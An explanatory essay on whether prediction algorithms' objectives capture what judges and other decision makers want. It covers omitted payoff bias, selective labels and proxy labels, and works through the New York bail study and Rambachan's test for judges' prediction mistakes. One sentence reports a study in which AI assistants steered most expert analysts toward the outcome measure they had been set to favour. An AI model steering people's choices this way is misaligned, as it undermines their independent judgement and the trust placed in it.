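# Whether algorithmic objective functions capture the full goals of human decision makers

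## Predictions, decisions and goals

Many decisions in courts, hospitals, firms and public agencies depend on a forecast. A judge deciding whether a defendant should wait for trial at home or in jail, for example, has to estimate whether that person would return to court if released. Algorithms trained on past records can make such forecasts too. The economists Ludwig and Mullainathan (2021) point out in *Fragile Algorithms and Fallible Decision-Makers* that decades of psychological research have found statistical models to predict more accurately than people, on average, across a range of tasks. This does not necessarily mean that judges, doctors and managers would decide better if they followed the algorithm.

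Accurate predictions alone do not show that an algorithm makes better decisions than a judge. The algorithm predicts one recorded outcome, such as whether a defendant will miss a court date. The judge may also care about the defendant's job, children at home or treating similar people alike, and may never have written any of this down. When the judge's decision does not match the algorithm's prediction, the judge may have misread the risk or considered something that the algorithm's builders left out.

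### How an algorithm learns to predict

The usual method is supervised learning. A developer collects past cases whose inputs and outcomes are known. For bail, the inputs might be the defendant's age, the current charge and any earlier missed court dates. The outcome the algorithm learns to predict is called the *label*, which in this example is whether the defendant missed court. Ludwig and Mullainathan observe that such a system consists of two algorithms. A training algorithm takes the past cases and produces a prediction algorithm, which takes the inputs of a new case and returns a number. If the label is yes or no, that number is a probability, the predicted risk.

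Training requires an exact rule for how bad each wrong forecast is. This rule is the loss. The *objective function* is the quantity that the training procedure minimises or maximises, usually the loss over all the past cases. Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2017), in *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, a study of bail in New York City, used a standard one:

$$L(y, m) = -\left[\,y \log m + (1-y)\log(1-m)\,\right]$$

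Here $y$ is 1 if the defendant missed court and 0 otherwise, and $m$ is the predicted risk. A forecast of 30% has a loss of 0.36 if the defendant appears and 1.20 if the defendant does not. A forecast of 90% for someone who then appears has a loss of 2.30, so confident errors produce large losses. If 30% of a group of defendants with identical inputs miss court, the group's average loss is smallest when $m$ is 0.3. Training therefore pulls predicted risks towards observed frequencies. Developers then check the result on cases they kept out of training, because a flexible formula can fit chance patterns in one dataset and predict poorly on new cases.

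That formula uses only the forecast and the actual outcome. It does not include a defendant's lost job unless a developer adds it.

### From a risk to a decision

To decide whether to jail a defendant with a predicted risk of 30%, a court must also weigh the harm of jail against the harm of a missed court date. Suppose a missed court date does one unit of harm and jailing a defendant does 0.4 units. Releasing someone with risk $m$ then has an expected harm of $m$, so jail is the better choice only when $m$ exceeds 0.4. A court that puts the harm of jail at 0.2 should jail everyone above 20%, given the same predictions. The threshold is a value judgement, so it cannot be estimated from past cases. According to Ludwig and Mullainathan, the people who build the algorithm sometimes set the threshold alone, government agencies sometimes set it, and sometimes the two set it together.

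When the number of places is fixed, as with jail beds or slots in a care programme, officials can rank everyone by predicted risk and fill the places from the top of the list instead of choosing a threshold. But ranking people this way still means treating predicted risk as the only relevant difference between them.

Economists use *payoff* for everything a decision maker gains or loses from a decision, measured or not. An invented example shows how much can depend on a small part of the payoff. A court has a hundred defendants and fifty jail places. Fifty of the defendants have jobs and a 30% risk of missing court, and the other fifty are unemployed and have a 25% risk. An algorithm that ranks defendants by risk would jail the employed, which averts 15 missed court dates. Jailing the unemployed would avert only 12.5, so a judge who does that looks worse than the algorithm.

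Now let the judge think that jailing an employed person does some extra harm, because the person will probably lose the job. Count that harm in missed court dates:

| Extra cost of jailing one employed person | Net benefit of jailing the employed | Net benefit of jailing the unemployed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 15 | 12.5 |
| 0.05 | 12.5 | 12.5 |
| 0.1 | 10 | 12.5 |

The result reverses if the harm is set at 0.1, and the tipping point is 0.05, a twentieth of a missed date. The risk figures are correct in every row. The result changed because the harm falls on some defendants and not on others. If jailing any defendant did an extra 0.1 of harm, the totals would be 10 and 7.5 and the algorithm's ranking would stand.

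Ludwig and Mullainathan use the term *omitted payoff bias* for the general problem of wrongly judging an algorithm better than a person because the comparison left out some of what the person cares about. The danger is greater for some decisions than for others. Kleinberg and colleagues chose bail partly because the law requires judges to consider little beyond a forecast. They contrast it with sentencing, where deterrence, retribution and remorse all matter. Nobody measures these, so better forecasts of reoffending would not show that an algorithm hands down better sentences.

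The example also shows that unmeasured goals can justify only some choices. If the risks are 30% and 25%, a slight concern for people's jobs is enough to justify the judge's choice. If they are 60% and 10%, the judge would have to value each job at more than half a missed court date. The wider the gap in risk, the more the judge must value an unmeasured goal for it to explain the choice, and at some point the required value becomes implausible.

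### Three explanations for one disagreement

Suppose the judge in the example does jail the fifty unemployed defendants. There are three candidate explanations.

The judge's goals may differ from the algorithm's objective, with a lost job given a weight above 0.05. Or the judge may have *private information*, meaning facts that are missing from the algorithm's data. Perhaps all fifty unemployed defendants came to the hearing alone, while most of the unemployed people behind the 25% figure had brought a relative. If defendants who come alone would miss court 40% of the time, jailing these fifty prevents 20 missed dates, and the judge does better than the algorithm by the algorithm's own measure. The remaining possibility is a *prediction mistake*. For example, the judge may remember a few unemployed defendants who vanished, and so put the risk at 35% when it is 25%.

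In each story, the court's records show fifty unemployed people in jail, fifty employed people at home, and about fifteen missed dates among those at home. The judge's choice reveals which group the judge thought it better to jail, all things considered, but it does not reveal the judge's beliefs and values separately. A researcher who can assume any values can make almost any beliefs fit. The explanations can also combine, even when neither the misjudgement nor the concern for jobs would be enough alone. For example, a judge who puts the unemployed defendants' risk at 28% and the harm of a lost job at 0.03 will jail the unemployed, since 0.30 minus 0.03 is less than 0.28.

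Private information does not guarantee a better decision, either. Ludwig and Mullainathan describe the algorithm's data as longer, because it covers far more cases than any judge has heard, and the judge's as wider, because it includes more about each case. They then imagine two judges. One uses the extra facts to correct the algorithm's errors. The other always draws the wrong inference from those facts and would do better to follow the algorithm, even though it lacks them. Both judges depart from the algorithm's recommendation (an *override*), and both can truthfully say that they saw something missing from its data.

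### Outcomes that nobody observed

The defendants' outcomes cannot fully settle the matter because half of the defendants were jailed. A jailed defendant cannot miss court, so nobody learns what that person would have done if released. This is the *selective labels* problem, in which outcomes are recorded only for people who received one of the possible decisions.

Outcomes are missing for only one kind of disagreement between algorithm and judge. If the algorithm recommends jail for someone the judge released, the record shows whether jail would have prevented a missed court date. If it recommends release for someone the judge jailed, there is no record of whether that person would have appeared. Substituting the outcomes of released defendants who look similar on paper fails when the judge acted on information that is not in the data. Two unemployed defendants of the same age on the same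 charge may differ in something the judge saw, and that difference may be why only one was released. The 25% in the example came from unemployed people whom earlier judges had chosen to release, so it may be wrong for those they jailed.

The same gap occurs wherever a decision determines which outcomes can be observed. Employers see how the people they hired perform, but not how the rejected applicants would have performed. Researchers can partly correct for this, such as by using *quasi-random assignment*, the allocation of cases by rota or chance. Kleinberg and colleagues used it to compare strict and lenient judges who had heard similar cases.

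### Three ways for an objective to fall short

Three separate faults can divide an algorithm's objective from the purpose of the decision, and each calls for a different repair.

An objective function can omit a goal altogether. Remorse at sentencing is an example, and so is the lost job above. Ludwig and Mullainathan attribute much of what people call algorithmic bias to this kind of omission, because society cares about fairness as well as accuracy and the builders pursued accuracy alone. More data on the same label will not help, because the label doesn't measure the missing goal. Someone has to add the goal to the objective or let a person apply it.

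A goal can be present but badly measured. The label is then a *proxy*, a recorded measure that stands in for something that matters but isn't recorded. *Measurement and Fairness* (Jacobs and Wallach, 2019) applies to this problem the methods that psychologists and political scientists use for things they cannot observe directly. One of its examples is teacher effectiveness, which many American school districts estimate from changes in pupils' test scores. The paper retells the case of a respected New York teacher with over 26 years' experience who scored 6 out of 100 one year and 96 the next, though his teaching can hardly have changed that much. Jacobs and Wallach ask users of any such measure to write down their assumptions about how it relates to what it is meant to measure, and then to test those assumptions.

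The harm a poor measure does depends on whether its errors are random or systematic. Random errors tend to cancel out over many cases, but systematic errors remain. Men, for example, overstate their height on dating sites by more than women do, and collecting more profiles will not correct that. Arrest, a common stand-in for crime, has the same defect, since police make some false arrests and many crimes lead to no arrest. The 2024 paper *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* notes that researchers often assume such errors are random, although the evidence on arrest and offending suggests otherwise. Ordinary accuracy checks will not reveal the problem, because the held-out cases have the same faulty labels.

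Coston (2026), in *Falsifying Discriminant Validity of Predictive Algorithms*, offers a partial check on what an algorithm is predicting. The analyst names something the algorithm should not be predicting, such as race, and tests whether it predicts the acceptable proxy better than it predicts race. In an admissions example, the algorithm passed the test for gender, but the test could not establish a pass for race, which Coston treats as inconclusive. The check covers only the variables that someone has thought to name.

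The remaining fault is that the label may accurately record the right outcome, but under the wrong decision. Patients who received intensive care may have stayed well because of it, so an algorithm trained on their records will rate similar patients as low-risk even when the goal is to predict how they would fare without that care. Zhang and Coston (2026), in *When Do LLMs Model the Right Target?*, call this effect of past decisions on the outcomes in training data *decision dependency*. Under suitable conditions, training only on people who received the decision being considered removes this dependency.

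### Where the targets come from

People worried about measuring one thing and wanting another long before machine learning. The management scholar Steven Kerr published *On the folly of rewarding A, while hoping for B* in 1975 and updated it two decades later. The article describes organisations that reward one behaviour and hope for a different one. One example in Kerr (1995) is an insurance company that wanted its staff to pay surgical claims accurately. It measured accuracy by counting returned cheques and letters of complaint. New employees soon learned the office rule, "When in doubt, pay it out!" The firm's label recorded underpayments but missed most overpayments, because policyholders who received too much usually kept quiet.

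Kerr blamed, among other causes, managers' fascination with simple, quantifiable standards and their neglect of work that is hard to see. He also allowed for hypocrisy, since sometimes the organisation is getting what it wants and the stated goal is for show. Boettger and Greer (1994), in *On the Wisdom of Rewarding A While Hoping for B*, replied that organisations frequently have to serve two contradictory goals, so a reward that conflicts with the official goal can be deliberate. A researcher therefore cannot assume that a written goal, whether in a bail statute or a company's mission statement, is all that an organisation or its staff are pursuing.

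Kerr's employees followed the reward even though they knew what the firm hoped for. A training algorithm has only the objective function, so the choice of label matters more. Passi and Barocas (2019) studied how people make that choice in *Problem Formulation and Fairness*, which draws on six months that one of them spent in a corporate data science team. A subsidiary they call CarCorp sold car dealers the details of people with poor credit who wanted a loan. Its managers wanted to improve the "quality" of these leads so that dealers would keep buying. The teams decided that a good lead was one that a particular dealer would finance. Few dealers shared their approval decisions, so the teams used credit scores instead. CarCorp had scores for only about a tenth of its leads, and only as ranges that overlapped between suppliers, so the teams narrowed the question again, to whether a person's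 score was above 500.

Passi and Barocas call the result "a *chain* of proxies". Each step was reasonable given the data, and nobody meant to abandon the original aim. The models did little better than chance for credit scores near 500, and the company halted the project. A business analyst later explained the failure by saying it was hard to tell one bad credit score from another, as if predicting the proxy had been the project's goal.

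Other organisations also let the available data shape the target, as CarCorp did. In *Measurement as Bricolage*, Guerdan, Saxena and colleagues (2025) interviewed fifteen data scientists in education and health care, who weighed validity, simplicity, predictability, portability and resource requirements when choosing what to predict. Some replaced a candidate outcome when it proved too hard to predict. A label can therefore be chosen partly because an algorithm predicts it well, which is a poor reason to think that it captures what a doctor or a teacher is trying to achieve. AI assistants can also influence the choice. Zhang and Coston cite a study by the AI company Anthropic in which 92% of expert analysts chose the outcome measure that researchers had randomly assigned their AI assistant to favour.

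## Bail in New York City: an algorithm compared with judges

Kleinberg and colleagues used records of about 1.46 million arrests made in New York City between November 2008 and November 2013. Many of these cases never reached a bail decision, often because the police sent the person home with a ticket to appear in court or because the case ended at the first hearing. In 758,027 cases, a judge had to decide whether to release the defendant. The researchers set aside about 203,000 of these for a final check and worked with the other 554,689. Judges released 73.6% of these 554,689 defendants, and 15.2% of those released later failed to appear in court.

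New York law required judges to consider only the risk that a defendant would not return to court, whereas most states also have judges consider danger to the public. Failure to appear was therefore the natural outcome for the algorithm to predict. The researchers use "crime" as shorthand for this outcome, so their headline result for New York, that an algorithm could cut crime by about a quarter, refers to missed court dates.

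The algorithm mainly used the current charge, the defendant's criminal record (including earlier failures to appear) and age. It did not use race, nor did it use employment or family circumstances, which the data did not contain. The researchers used gradient-boosted decision trees. A decision tree sorts people into groups through a series of yes-or-no splits, such as whether they have missed court before, and assigns each final group a predicted risk. Boosting adds together many small trees, each fitted to the errors left by the earlier ones. Trees can detect facts that matter only in combination. Logistic regression, a much older and simpler method, would also have improved on the judges' decisions, but the gain from the trees was about 25% larger.

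The judges and the algorithm agreed about most low-risk defendants, and the judges released more than 90% of them. They disagreed about high-risk defendants. The judges released 48.5% of the riskiest 1%, and 56.3% of those released failed to appear.

That isn't necessarily a mistake, since a judge who thinks jail does great harm might knowingly accept such a risk. The decision is harder to defend if the same judge jails people with much lower risk, but because of the selective labels problem, we can't observe how those people would have behaved if released. Kleinberg and colleagues addressed this problem by comparing judges with each other.

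### Contraction: making a lenient judge stricter

Courtroom schedules determined which judge heard which case, so judges who worked in the same courthouse on the same weekday in the same month saw similar defendants on average. The researchers found 577 combinations of courthouse, weekday and month with at least five judges, and sorted the judges in each into fifths by leniency. The most lenient fifth released 82.9% of defendants and the strictest about 61%.

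The researchers then used a method called contraction, because it shrinks the group of released defendants. They started with the defendants whom the most lenient judges had released, all of whom have recorded outcomes. They ranked these defendants by predicted risk and hypothetically jailed them, riskiest first, until the release rate fell to that of a stricter group of judges. They then counted the failures to appear among the defendants who were still released and compared the result with the stricter judges' result. Because the method never releases anyone whom a judge had jailed, the researchers didn't have to guess how a jailed defendant would have behaved.

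| Judges, by leniency | Extra defendants jailed, compared with the most lenient fifth | Fall in failures to appear under the judges | Fall from jailing as many people by predicted risk | Extra jailing needed to match the judges' fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second fifth | 6.6 points | 9.9% | 20.1% | 2.8 points |
| Third fifth | 9.6 points | 13.7% | 26.9% | 4.2 points |
| Fourth fifth | 13.5 points | 20.6% | 34.9% | 6.8 points |
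| Strictest fifth | 22.3 points | 30.7% | 49.8% | 11.2 points |

Stricter judges prevented more missed court dates than the lenient ones, but they jailed roughly twice as many extra people as they needed to do so. If the second most lenient fifth of judges had jailed defendants in order of predicted risk, all of their additional detentions could have come from the riskiest 12% of defendants, but only a third did. The rest came from across the whole range of risk, including people with very little chance of missing court.

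If the most lenient judges were unusually good at spotting danger signs missing from the data, the people they released would be safer than the data indicated, and part of the improvement shown in the table would be due to those judges' skill rather than the algorithm's ranking. To check this, Kleinberg and colleagues trained a separate algorithm only on defendants released by the lenient judges and used it to predict the behaviour of those released by stricter judges. If the lenient judges had this skill, the predicted risk would have been too low, but the predictions closely matched the actual outcomes.

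So contraction deals fairly convincingly with selective labels. It shows that the stricter judges did not choose whom to jail in order of flight risk, but it can't show whether they misread the risk or were pursuing another goal.

### Re-ranking every defendant

Contraction can only simulate jailing more people. To jail fewer, a city has to release some defendants its judges would have detained. The researchers simulated this with a second exercise, called re-ranking. They ordered all defendants by predicted risk, regardless of what the judge had decided, and released them in that order, starting with those at lowest risk, until they reached a chosen release rate.

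Some defendants whom this rule would release had in fact been jailed, so they have no recorded outcome. The researchers assigned them the failure rate of released defendants with similar records, using cases they had not used for training.

Counting everyone who came before a judge, jailed or not, 11.3% of defendants failed to appear under the judges' actual decisions. The algorithm's re-ranking lowered this to 8.5% at the same release rate, a fall of 24.7%. Alternatively, the city could have kept failures at the judges' level and jailed 41.9% fewer people, detaining about 15% of defendants instead of 26%. Neither comparison requires weighing missed court dates against jail time, because in each one outcome improves while the other stays the same. Kleinberg and colleagues call this a dominance argument. The re-ranking also did better than each of the 25 judges with the largest caseloads,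 so a few poor decision makers do not explain the gain.

Information that judges see but the data do not record could bias these results much more than those from contraction. The researchers give the example of gang tattoos. If judges never released a young person who had one, a rule that released all young defendants would look far safer than it was.

Two calculations reduce the problem. One treats the re-ranking as swaps, each of which jails a risky person and releases a safer one. Most of the improvement came from jailing the riskier people, whom judges had released and whose behaviour is therefore on record.

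The other calculation makes pessimistic assumptions about the additional people the algorithm would release. If the most lenient judges release 70 of every 100 defendants whose predicted risk is 20%, Kleinberg and colleagues accept the 20% figure for up to 70 of them. If the rule releases more than 70, they multiply the predicted risk of the additional people by some factor. When they double it, the rule still produces 21.2% fewer failures to appear at the judges' release rate, or 34.9% fewer people in jail at the judges' failure rate. If they assume that every additional person will miss court, which would mean the lenient judges never jailed anyone unnecessarily, the reductions are 14.4% and 18.5%. Much of the gain therefore remains even if judges have excellent private information about who will miss court, but the calculation does not account for anything else judges might care about.

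The researchers repeated the re-ranking with 151,461 felony defendants arrested between 1990 and 2009 in 40 large urban US counties. Most of these places ask judges to consider new offences as well as flight, so the label covered both. The simulated gains were smaller but still considerable: 18.8% fewer failures or re-arrests at the same release rate, or 24.5% fewer people in jail at the same rate of failures or re-arrests. The records do not identify the judges, so the researchers could not repeat the contraction exercise.

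All of these simulations assume that judges follow every recommendation, so overrides could shrink the gains or add to them.

### Checking for other goals

New York's judges may have ignored the instruction to consider only flight risk. A judge who worried mainly about violence could reasonably release a shoplifter who often misses court and jail a dangerous man who always turns up, but that judge would look incompetent in a ranking based only on flight risk.

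Kleinberg and colleagues therefore measured how re-ranking would change re-arrests, then trained further algorithms to predict re-arrest itself. Each figure below is a simulated reduction compared with the judges' decisions, with the same share of defendants released.

| Outcome the algorithm learned to predict | Failure to appear | Re-arrest for any crime | Re-arrest for violent crime | Re-arrest for murder, rape or robbery |
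|---|---|---|---|---|
| Failure to appear | 24.7% | 11.1% | 15.0% | 13.3% |
| Re-arrest for any crime | 15.0% | 17.7% | 30.9% | 40.9% |
| Re-arrest for murder, rape or robbery | 3.4% | 8.4% | 42.8% | 57.3% |

Every entry in the table is an improvement. An algorithm trained only on flight still reduces serious violence, because people who are likely to miss court are also more likely than average to be arrested again. If the hypothetical judge who cares about violence were typical, the top row would show a rise in violent re-arrests. It shows a fall, so that judge cannot be typical.

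The table also shows how much the choice of label matters. Training on the most serious crimes would have reduced re-arrests for those crimes by 57.3%, against 13.3% for the version trained on flight, but would have given up most of the improvement in court attendance. Every row beats the judges whatever weights are given to the columns, so that comparison doesn't require anyone to decide how many missed court dates are as bad as one robbery, but choosing between the rows does. Re-arrest is also a flawed proxy for crime, for the reasons given earlier, so the last three columns reflect any biases in policing.

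Racial equity is a different kind of goal because it concerns who goes to jail, not what happens afterwards. Black and Hispanic people made up 82.0% of the defendants and 88.9% of those whom the judges jailed. Without constraints, the algorithm raised the latter share slightly, to 90.1%, even though it had no information on race. To limit this share, the researchers ranked defendants separately within each racial group and stopped jailing Black and Hispanic defendants once they reached the numbers the judges had jailed. Failures to appear still fell by 24.6%, almost as much as without the limit. They fell by 23.0% under a tighter limit, which matched each group's share of the jail population to its share of defendants. The tightest limit capped each group's share of the jail population at its share of defendants or of those jailed by the judges, whichever was lower, and failures to appear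 fell by 22.7%.

The judges' decisions produced more racial disparity and more missed court dates than the constrained rankings did. A concern for racial balance therefore cannot explain their choices, at least if balance means shares of the jail population. But a court applying those constraints would have to consider a defendant's race when deciding on detention, even if the risk prediction left it out.

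Judges also face constraints that an algorithm trained on past cases does not take into account. When the jail is full, a judge may have to release people who would otherwise be detained. A simulation that can spread its detentions freely over five years would then have an unfair advantage. Kleinberg and colleagues reran their simulation with the release rate fixed at the judges' level in each quarter, and then in each quarter within each borough. Under the stricter constraint, 8.6% of defendants failed to appear, compared with 8.5% without it. Matching the judges' failure rate required jailing 15.6% of defendants instead of 15.3%. Long-lasting shortages of jail space are therefore unlikely to explain the algorithm's advantage, but a quarterly constraint does not account for shortages that last only a few days.

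The pattern was the same among people whom judges released without bail. The riskiest 1% of that group failed to appear 59.2% of the time. When judges did set bail, they might have recognised a high-risk defendant and chosen an amount meant to keep that person in jail, but misjudged how much the defendant could pay. That explanation doesn't apply to people released without bail.

### What the measured outcomes cannot settle

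The logic of these tests is easier to see in symbols. Let $\Delta c_k$ be the change in a measured harm $k$, such as missed court dates or robberies, when the ranking replaces the judges. Let $w_k$ be the weight that a judge puts on that harm. Unmeasured harms change by $\Delta u$, with weight $v$. The total change in harm is then

$$\Delta H = \sum_k w_k\,\Delta c_k + v\,\Delta u$$

If every $\Delta c_k$ is negative, their weighted sum is negative for any positive weights, which is why it was worth checking each outcome separately. Those checks don't cover the last term. If the ranking sends more parents of young children to jail, $\Delta u$ is positive, and if $v$ is large enough, the judge was right to decide differently.

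Re-ranking defendants at the judges' release rate prevents about 2.8 failures to appear for every hundred defendants. If, for illustration, it also put five more employed people per hundred defendants in jail, a judge who cared only about flight and jobs would have to value each job at more than 0.56 of a missed court date to prefer the original decisions. That is more than ten times the tipping point in the example at the start, but it is not an absurd value for somebody's livelihood. The true number of extra employed people in jail can't be worked out from the New York data. It could be five, zero, or negative if people with jobs tend to have records that lead to a low predicted risk.

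Kleinberg and colleagues have one more piece of evidence about how judges decide. They trained an algorithm to predict the judges' own decisions from the same records and then jailed people in the order in which judges would usually jail them. This "predicted judge" never used any information about who had missed court. Even so, at the jailing rate of the second-most lenient fifth it reduced failures to appear by 13.4%, compared with 9.9% for the actual judges. The researchers conclude that whatever makes judges depart from their usual pattern, perhaps mood or a defendant's manner in court, is mostly noise. (Ludwig and Mullainathan later looked for one source of this variation in defendants' mug shots.)

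This finding is persuasive about flight risk but is weaker evidence about judges' goals. If a judge made an exception for a defendant with a sick child at home, the reason would be unrelated to flight, but the exception would also count as noise under this test.

### The Philadelphia experiment

In their working paper, Kleinberg and colleagues turned to a 1981 experiment to address goals that nobody had recorded. Goldkamp and Gottfredson selected sixteen judges of the Philadelphia Municipal Court and chose eight at random to use draft bail guidelines, while the other eight carried on as before (*Judicial Decision Guidelines for Bail*, 1993). The guidelines were based on statistical predictions of whether a defendant would fail on release, for example by being re-arrested, though they long predated machine learning. The sixteen judges handled 1,920 cases in total.

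The judges with the guidelines made decisions that matched the recommendations much more often than the control group's did. They released more of the people arrested for the least serious offences and fewer of the highest-risk defendants.

Kleinberg and colleagues infer from this that the judges had not been making the best decisions even by their own standards, including any hidden goals such as protecting jobs and families. If they had been, a rule based on risk alone would have been a poorer guide than their own judgement, and they would have ignored it instead of changing their decisions as they did.

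The inference holds only if judges treat a guideline purely as information, and they may have other reasons to follow one. A guideline can protect a judge from blame when a released defendant commits a crime, a possibility that Albright's study of Kentucky later examined. It also saves effort on a busy day. Judges may also want to treat defendants as their colleagues do. The official summary of Goldkamp and Gottfredson's 1984 report of the same title credits the guidelines with making bail "more consistent and equitable". A judge who valued consistency as a goal in itself would move towards a shared guideline without learning anything new about risk.

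Even if the judges did use the guidelines only as information, the Philadelphia results are evidence only that they had something to learn about risk, and do not show that risk was all they cared about. The judge in the earlier example put the unemployed defendants' risk at 28% and valued a job at 0.03 of a missed court date. On learning that their true risk was 25%, this judge would start jailing the employed group instead, because 0.30 minus 0.03 is more than 0.25. The judge would still care about jobs as much as before.

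With only eight judges on each side, a few could also strongly influence the comparison. Kleinberg and colleagues treat the evidence as suggestive and call for more detailed experiments with decision aids. Rambachan later tested whether any goals of a specified kind could explain the judges' choices.

### Fragile algorithms and New York's new release tool

Ludwig and Mullainathan, two of the five researchers behind the bail study, reviewed the wider record of such tools four years later and found it disappointing. Many were no more accurate than the people they were supposed to help, and others had no visible effect on who went to jail. In some places judges returned to their old habits within a few years. Ludwig and Mullainathan attribute this to "shoddy construction". They call algorithms fragile because a few human choices, such as which outcome to predict, can ruin the result. Builders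 often leave out much of what the decision maker is trying to achieve. They also ignore selective labels when they evaluate their tools, and they do not find out how judges will use the predictions. Buyers and regulators have done little to stop badly built tools from reaching the courts.

The legal scholar Bernard Harcourt, whom Ludwig and Mullainathan quote, objected to risk tools altogether, arguing that they would "unquestionably aggravate" racial imbalance in prisons. The constrained rankings in the bail study are evidence that this effect is avoidable, at least in a simulation where everyone complies.

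Ludwig and Mullainathan's remedy is to design the algorithm around a model of what the decision maker wants. This is feasible for bail in New York, where a statute names the goal, but much less so for sentencing, whose goals are unmeasured. Careful design can correct a badly chosen label or a careless evaluation, but it cannot provide a way to measure remorse, so their diagnosis fits some failures better than others. They also have an interest in the argument, because they helped build such a tool for New York with money from the New York City Criminal Justice Agency, the non-profit that supplies release recommendations to the city's courts.

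From 2003 to 2019, the agency gave judges and lawyers a sheet of paper with a recommendation for or against release without bail, according to ideas42 (2021), a behavioural design firm that worked on the tool that replaced it. The recommendation was based on the defendant's criminal history and answers from an interview about community ties. Kleinberg and colleagues list six items, among them whether the person had a full-time activity such as a job or school and whether anyone was expected to come to court in support. They were therefore comparing an algorithm with judges who already had a simple checklist. The checklist was not especially good at predicting who would fail to appear. Among people arrested for felonies, 7% of those recommended for release failed to appear, against 16% of those not recommended.

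The replacement came into use in November 2019 (Fox and Peterson, *CJA's Updated Release Assessment*, 2020). It estimates how likely a defendant is to appear in court, and judges treat it as one factor among several. Ludwig and Mullainathan report that its builders used machine learning to find the relationship between the inputs and the outcome, then turned the result into a weighted sum that people can follow. According to the New York City Criminal Justice Agency's page *Release Assessment*, the factors and scoring formulas are public, and the assessment in any individual case can be inspected, challenged and corrected.

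Luminosity and the University of Chicago's Crime Lab New York (2020) list three aims in the subtitle of their report *Updating the New York City Criminal Justice Agency Release Assessment*: keeping appearance rates high, reducing unnecessary detention and reducing disparity. The score predicts only appearance, so the other two aims have to be pursued elsewhere, for instance in choosing which scores lead to a recommendation for release. The agency did expect the new version to recommend release for many more people than the old one.

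The 41.9% fall in jailing in the bail study comes from a simulation and does not estimate what this tool has achieved. The simulation used a more complicated algorithm and assumed that judges would obey it, whereas real judges can reject the tool's recommendations. A before-and-after comparison would not isolate the tool's effect either, because New York's bail reform took effect in January 2020, two months after the tool was introduced, and the pandemic reached the city's courts soon after.

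## Could other goals explain the judges' decisions?

The bail study tested rival goals one at a time, which works only for goals that leave some trace in court records. In *Identifying Prediction Mistakes in Observational Data*, Rambachan (2021) instead starts from a judge's decisions and checks whether any combination of goals and private information would make them right for someone who predicts the risks accurately. If none would, the judge is making prediction mistakes.

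Some goal can almost always explain a judge's decisions unless the researcher limits which goals to consider. For example, a judge who releases people with four earlier missed court dates and jails people with none may think jail does terrible harm to the first group and hardly any to the second. Rambachan proves that such an explanation exists for any pattern of decisions if the judge's payoff may vary with every recorded fact about a case. The proof requires only that, among defendants with the same recorded facts, those jailed could have been at least as risky as those released. That condition is easy to meet because nobody saw what the jailed defendants would have done if released.

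A test therefore needs an *exclusion restriction*, an assumption that some recorded facts can affect the judge's estimate of risk but not the judge's payoff. A researcher might allow age to affect both, because judges may want to be lenient with young defendants, but assume that earlier missed court dates affect only the estimate of risk.

Rambachan gives three ways to defend such an assumption. Researchers can follow what earlier studies assumed, appeal to laws and social norms about what a judge ought to consider, or try several assumptions and report how the answer changes. The appeal to law is the weakest of these for finding out what judges want, because a judge can pursue a goal that the law forbids.

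### Deriving the test

Suppose a judge sees a harm of $a$ in jailing someone who would have come to court, and a harm of $b$ in releasing someone who then misses it. Given everything the judge knows about a defendant, including private information, the risk is $p$. Release has an expected harm of $pb$ and jail has an expected harm of $(1-p)a$, so the judge should choose jail when

$$p > t = \frac{a}{a+b}$$

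In the earlier threshold example, jail harmed everyone equally. Here it counts as a harm only for people who would have appeared in court. This changes the formula, but the judge still has a single cut-off.

The researcher does not know $a$, $b$ or $t$. But $t$ must be the same for all defendants who share the payoff-relevant facts. Everyone the judge released had a risk of at most $t$, so the average risk in any subgroup of released defendants is at most $t$ as well. Everyone the judge jailed had a risk of at least $t$, and the same goes for the average of any jailed subgroup. Let $r_i$ be the share of released defendants in subgroup $i$ who missed court, and $d_j$ the share of jailed defendants in subgroup $j$ who would have missed it. Then for every pair of subgroups

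$$r_i \le t \le d_j$$

If some released subgroup missed court more often than some jailed subgroup could have done, no value of $t$ satisfies both halves.

An invented judge shows how this works. The judge hears 200 young defendants, and the researcher assumes that nothing except age affects the payoff.

| | No earlier missed dates | Earlier missed dates |
|---|---|---|
| Defendants | 100 | 100 |
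| Released | 80 | 60 |
| Released and missed court | 8 | 27 |
| Jailed | 20 | 40 |
| Most of the jailed who could have missed court | 6 | not needed |

Of the 60 people released despite earlier missed dates, 27 (45%) missed court again, so the judge's threshold must be at least 45% to justify releasing them. Of the 20 people jailed with clean records, at most 6 (30%) would have missed court, so the threshold can be no higher than 30%. No threshold meets both conditions. Private information does not explain the conflict, because however much the judge knew about each of the 60, the people released should have had risks below the threshold, and nearly half of them missed court.

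Jailing one of the 60 at random and releasing one of the 20 at random would also lower the expected number of missed court dates by at least 0.15, without changing the number of people in jail.

### Putting a limit on what the jailed would have done

The figure of 6 comes from a comparison with another judge. Suppose a rota sends similar defendants to a more lenient colleague, who jails 5 of every 100 young people with clean records and releases the other 95, of whom 9 miss court. Even if all 5 in jail would have missed court too, the total would be 14 in 100. The first judge released 80 of a similar 100, and 8 of them missed court, so at most 6 of the 20 in jail would have done so.

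Without this limit, the judge could always claim to have known that all 20 would abscond. The limit also depends heavily on how lenient the colleague is. If the colleague had released only 85 people, with the same 9 missed court dates, up to 16 of the 20 could have been bad risks, and the first judge would pass the test. Passing therefore does not show that a judge predicts well, because the data may be too weak to reveal the mistakes.

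The method needs quasi-random assignment, but it doesn't require the two judges to have the same goals or to be equally perceptive. Rambachan contrasts this with the bail study, which pooled the judges' decisions and compared them with an algorithm's. That comparison is evidence of prediction mistakes only if we assume that all judges share the same payoffs and the same quality of private information, and that payoffs do not vary with the defendant. Rambachan's test treats each judge separately and makes none of these assumptions.

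### New York's busiest judges

Rambachan and Ludwig (2024), in *Empirical Analysis of Prediction Mistakes in New York City Pretrial Data*, applied the test to the arrests used in the bail study. They took the 25 judges with the most cases, who had each heard at least 5,000 and together had heard 243,118. They sorted defendants into ten bands of predicted risk, using an algorithm trained on people whom other judges had released, because sorting by every recorded fact would have left about four cases of each type. They then ran the test under four assumptions about what might affect a judge's payoff.

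| Facts that may affect the payoff | Judges who fail | Judges who fail after correction for repeated testing |
|---|---|---|
| None | 48% | 24% |
| Race | 48% | 24% |
| Race and age | 48% | 20% |
| Race and whether the charge is a felony | 56% | 32% |

The correction is needed because one or two of the 25 judges could fail by chance. Even the lowest corrected figure means that 5 of the 25 made decisions that no payoff of the assumed kind could justify, regardless of how much weight they put on jail for each race and age group or what they had noticed in court.

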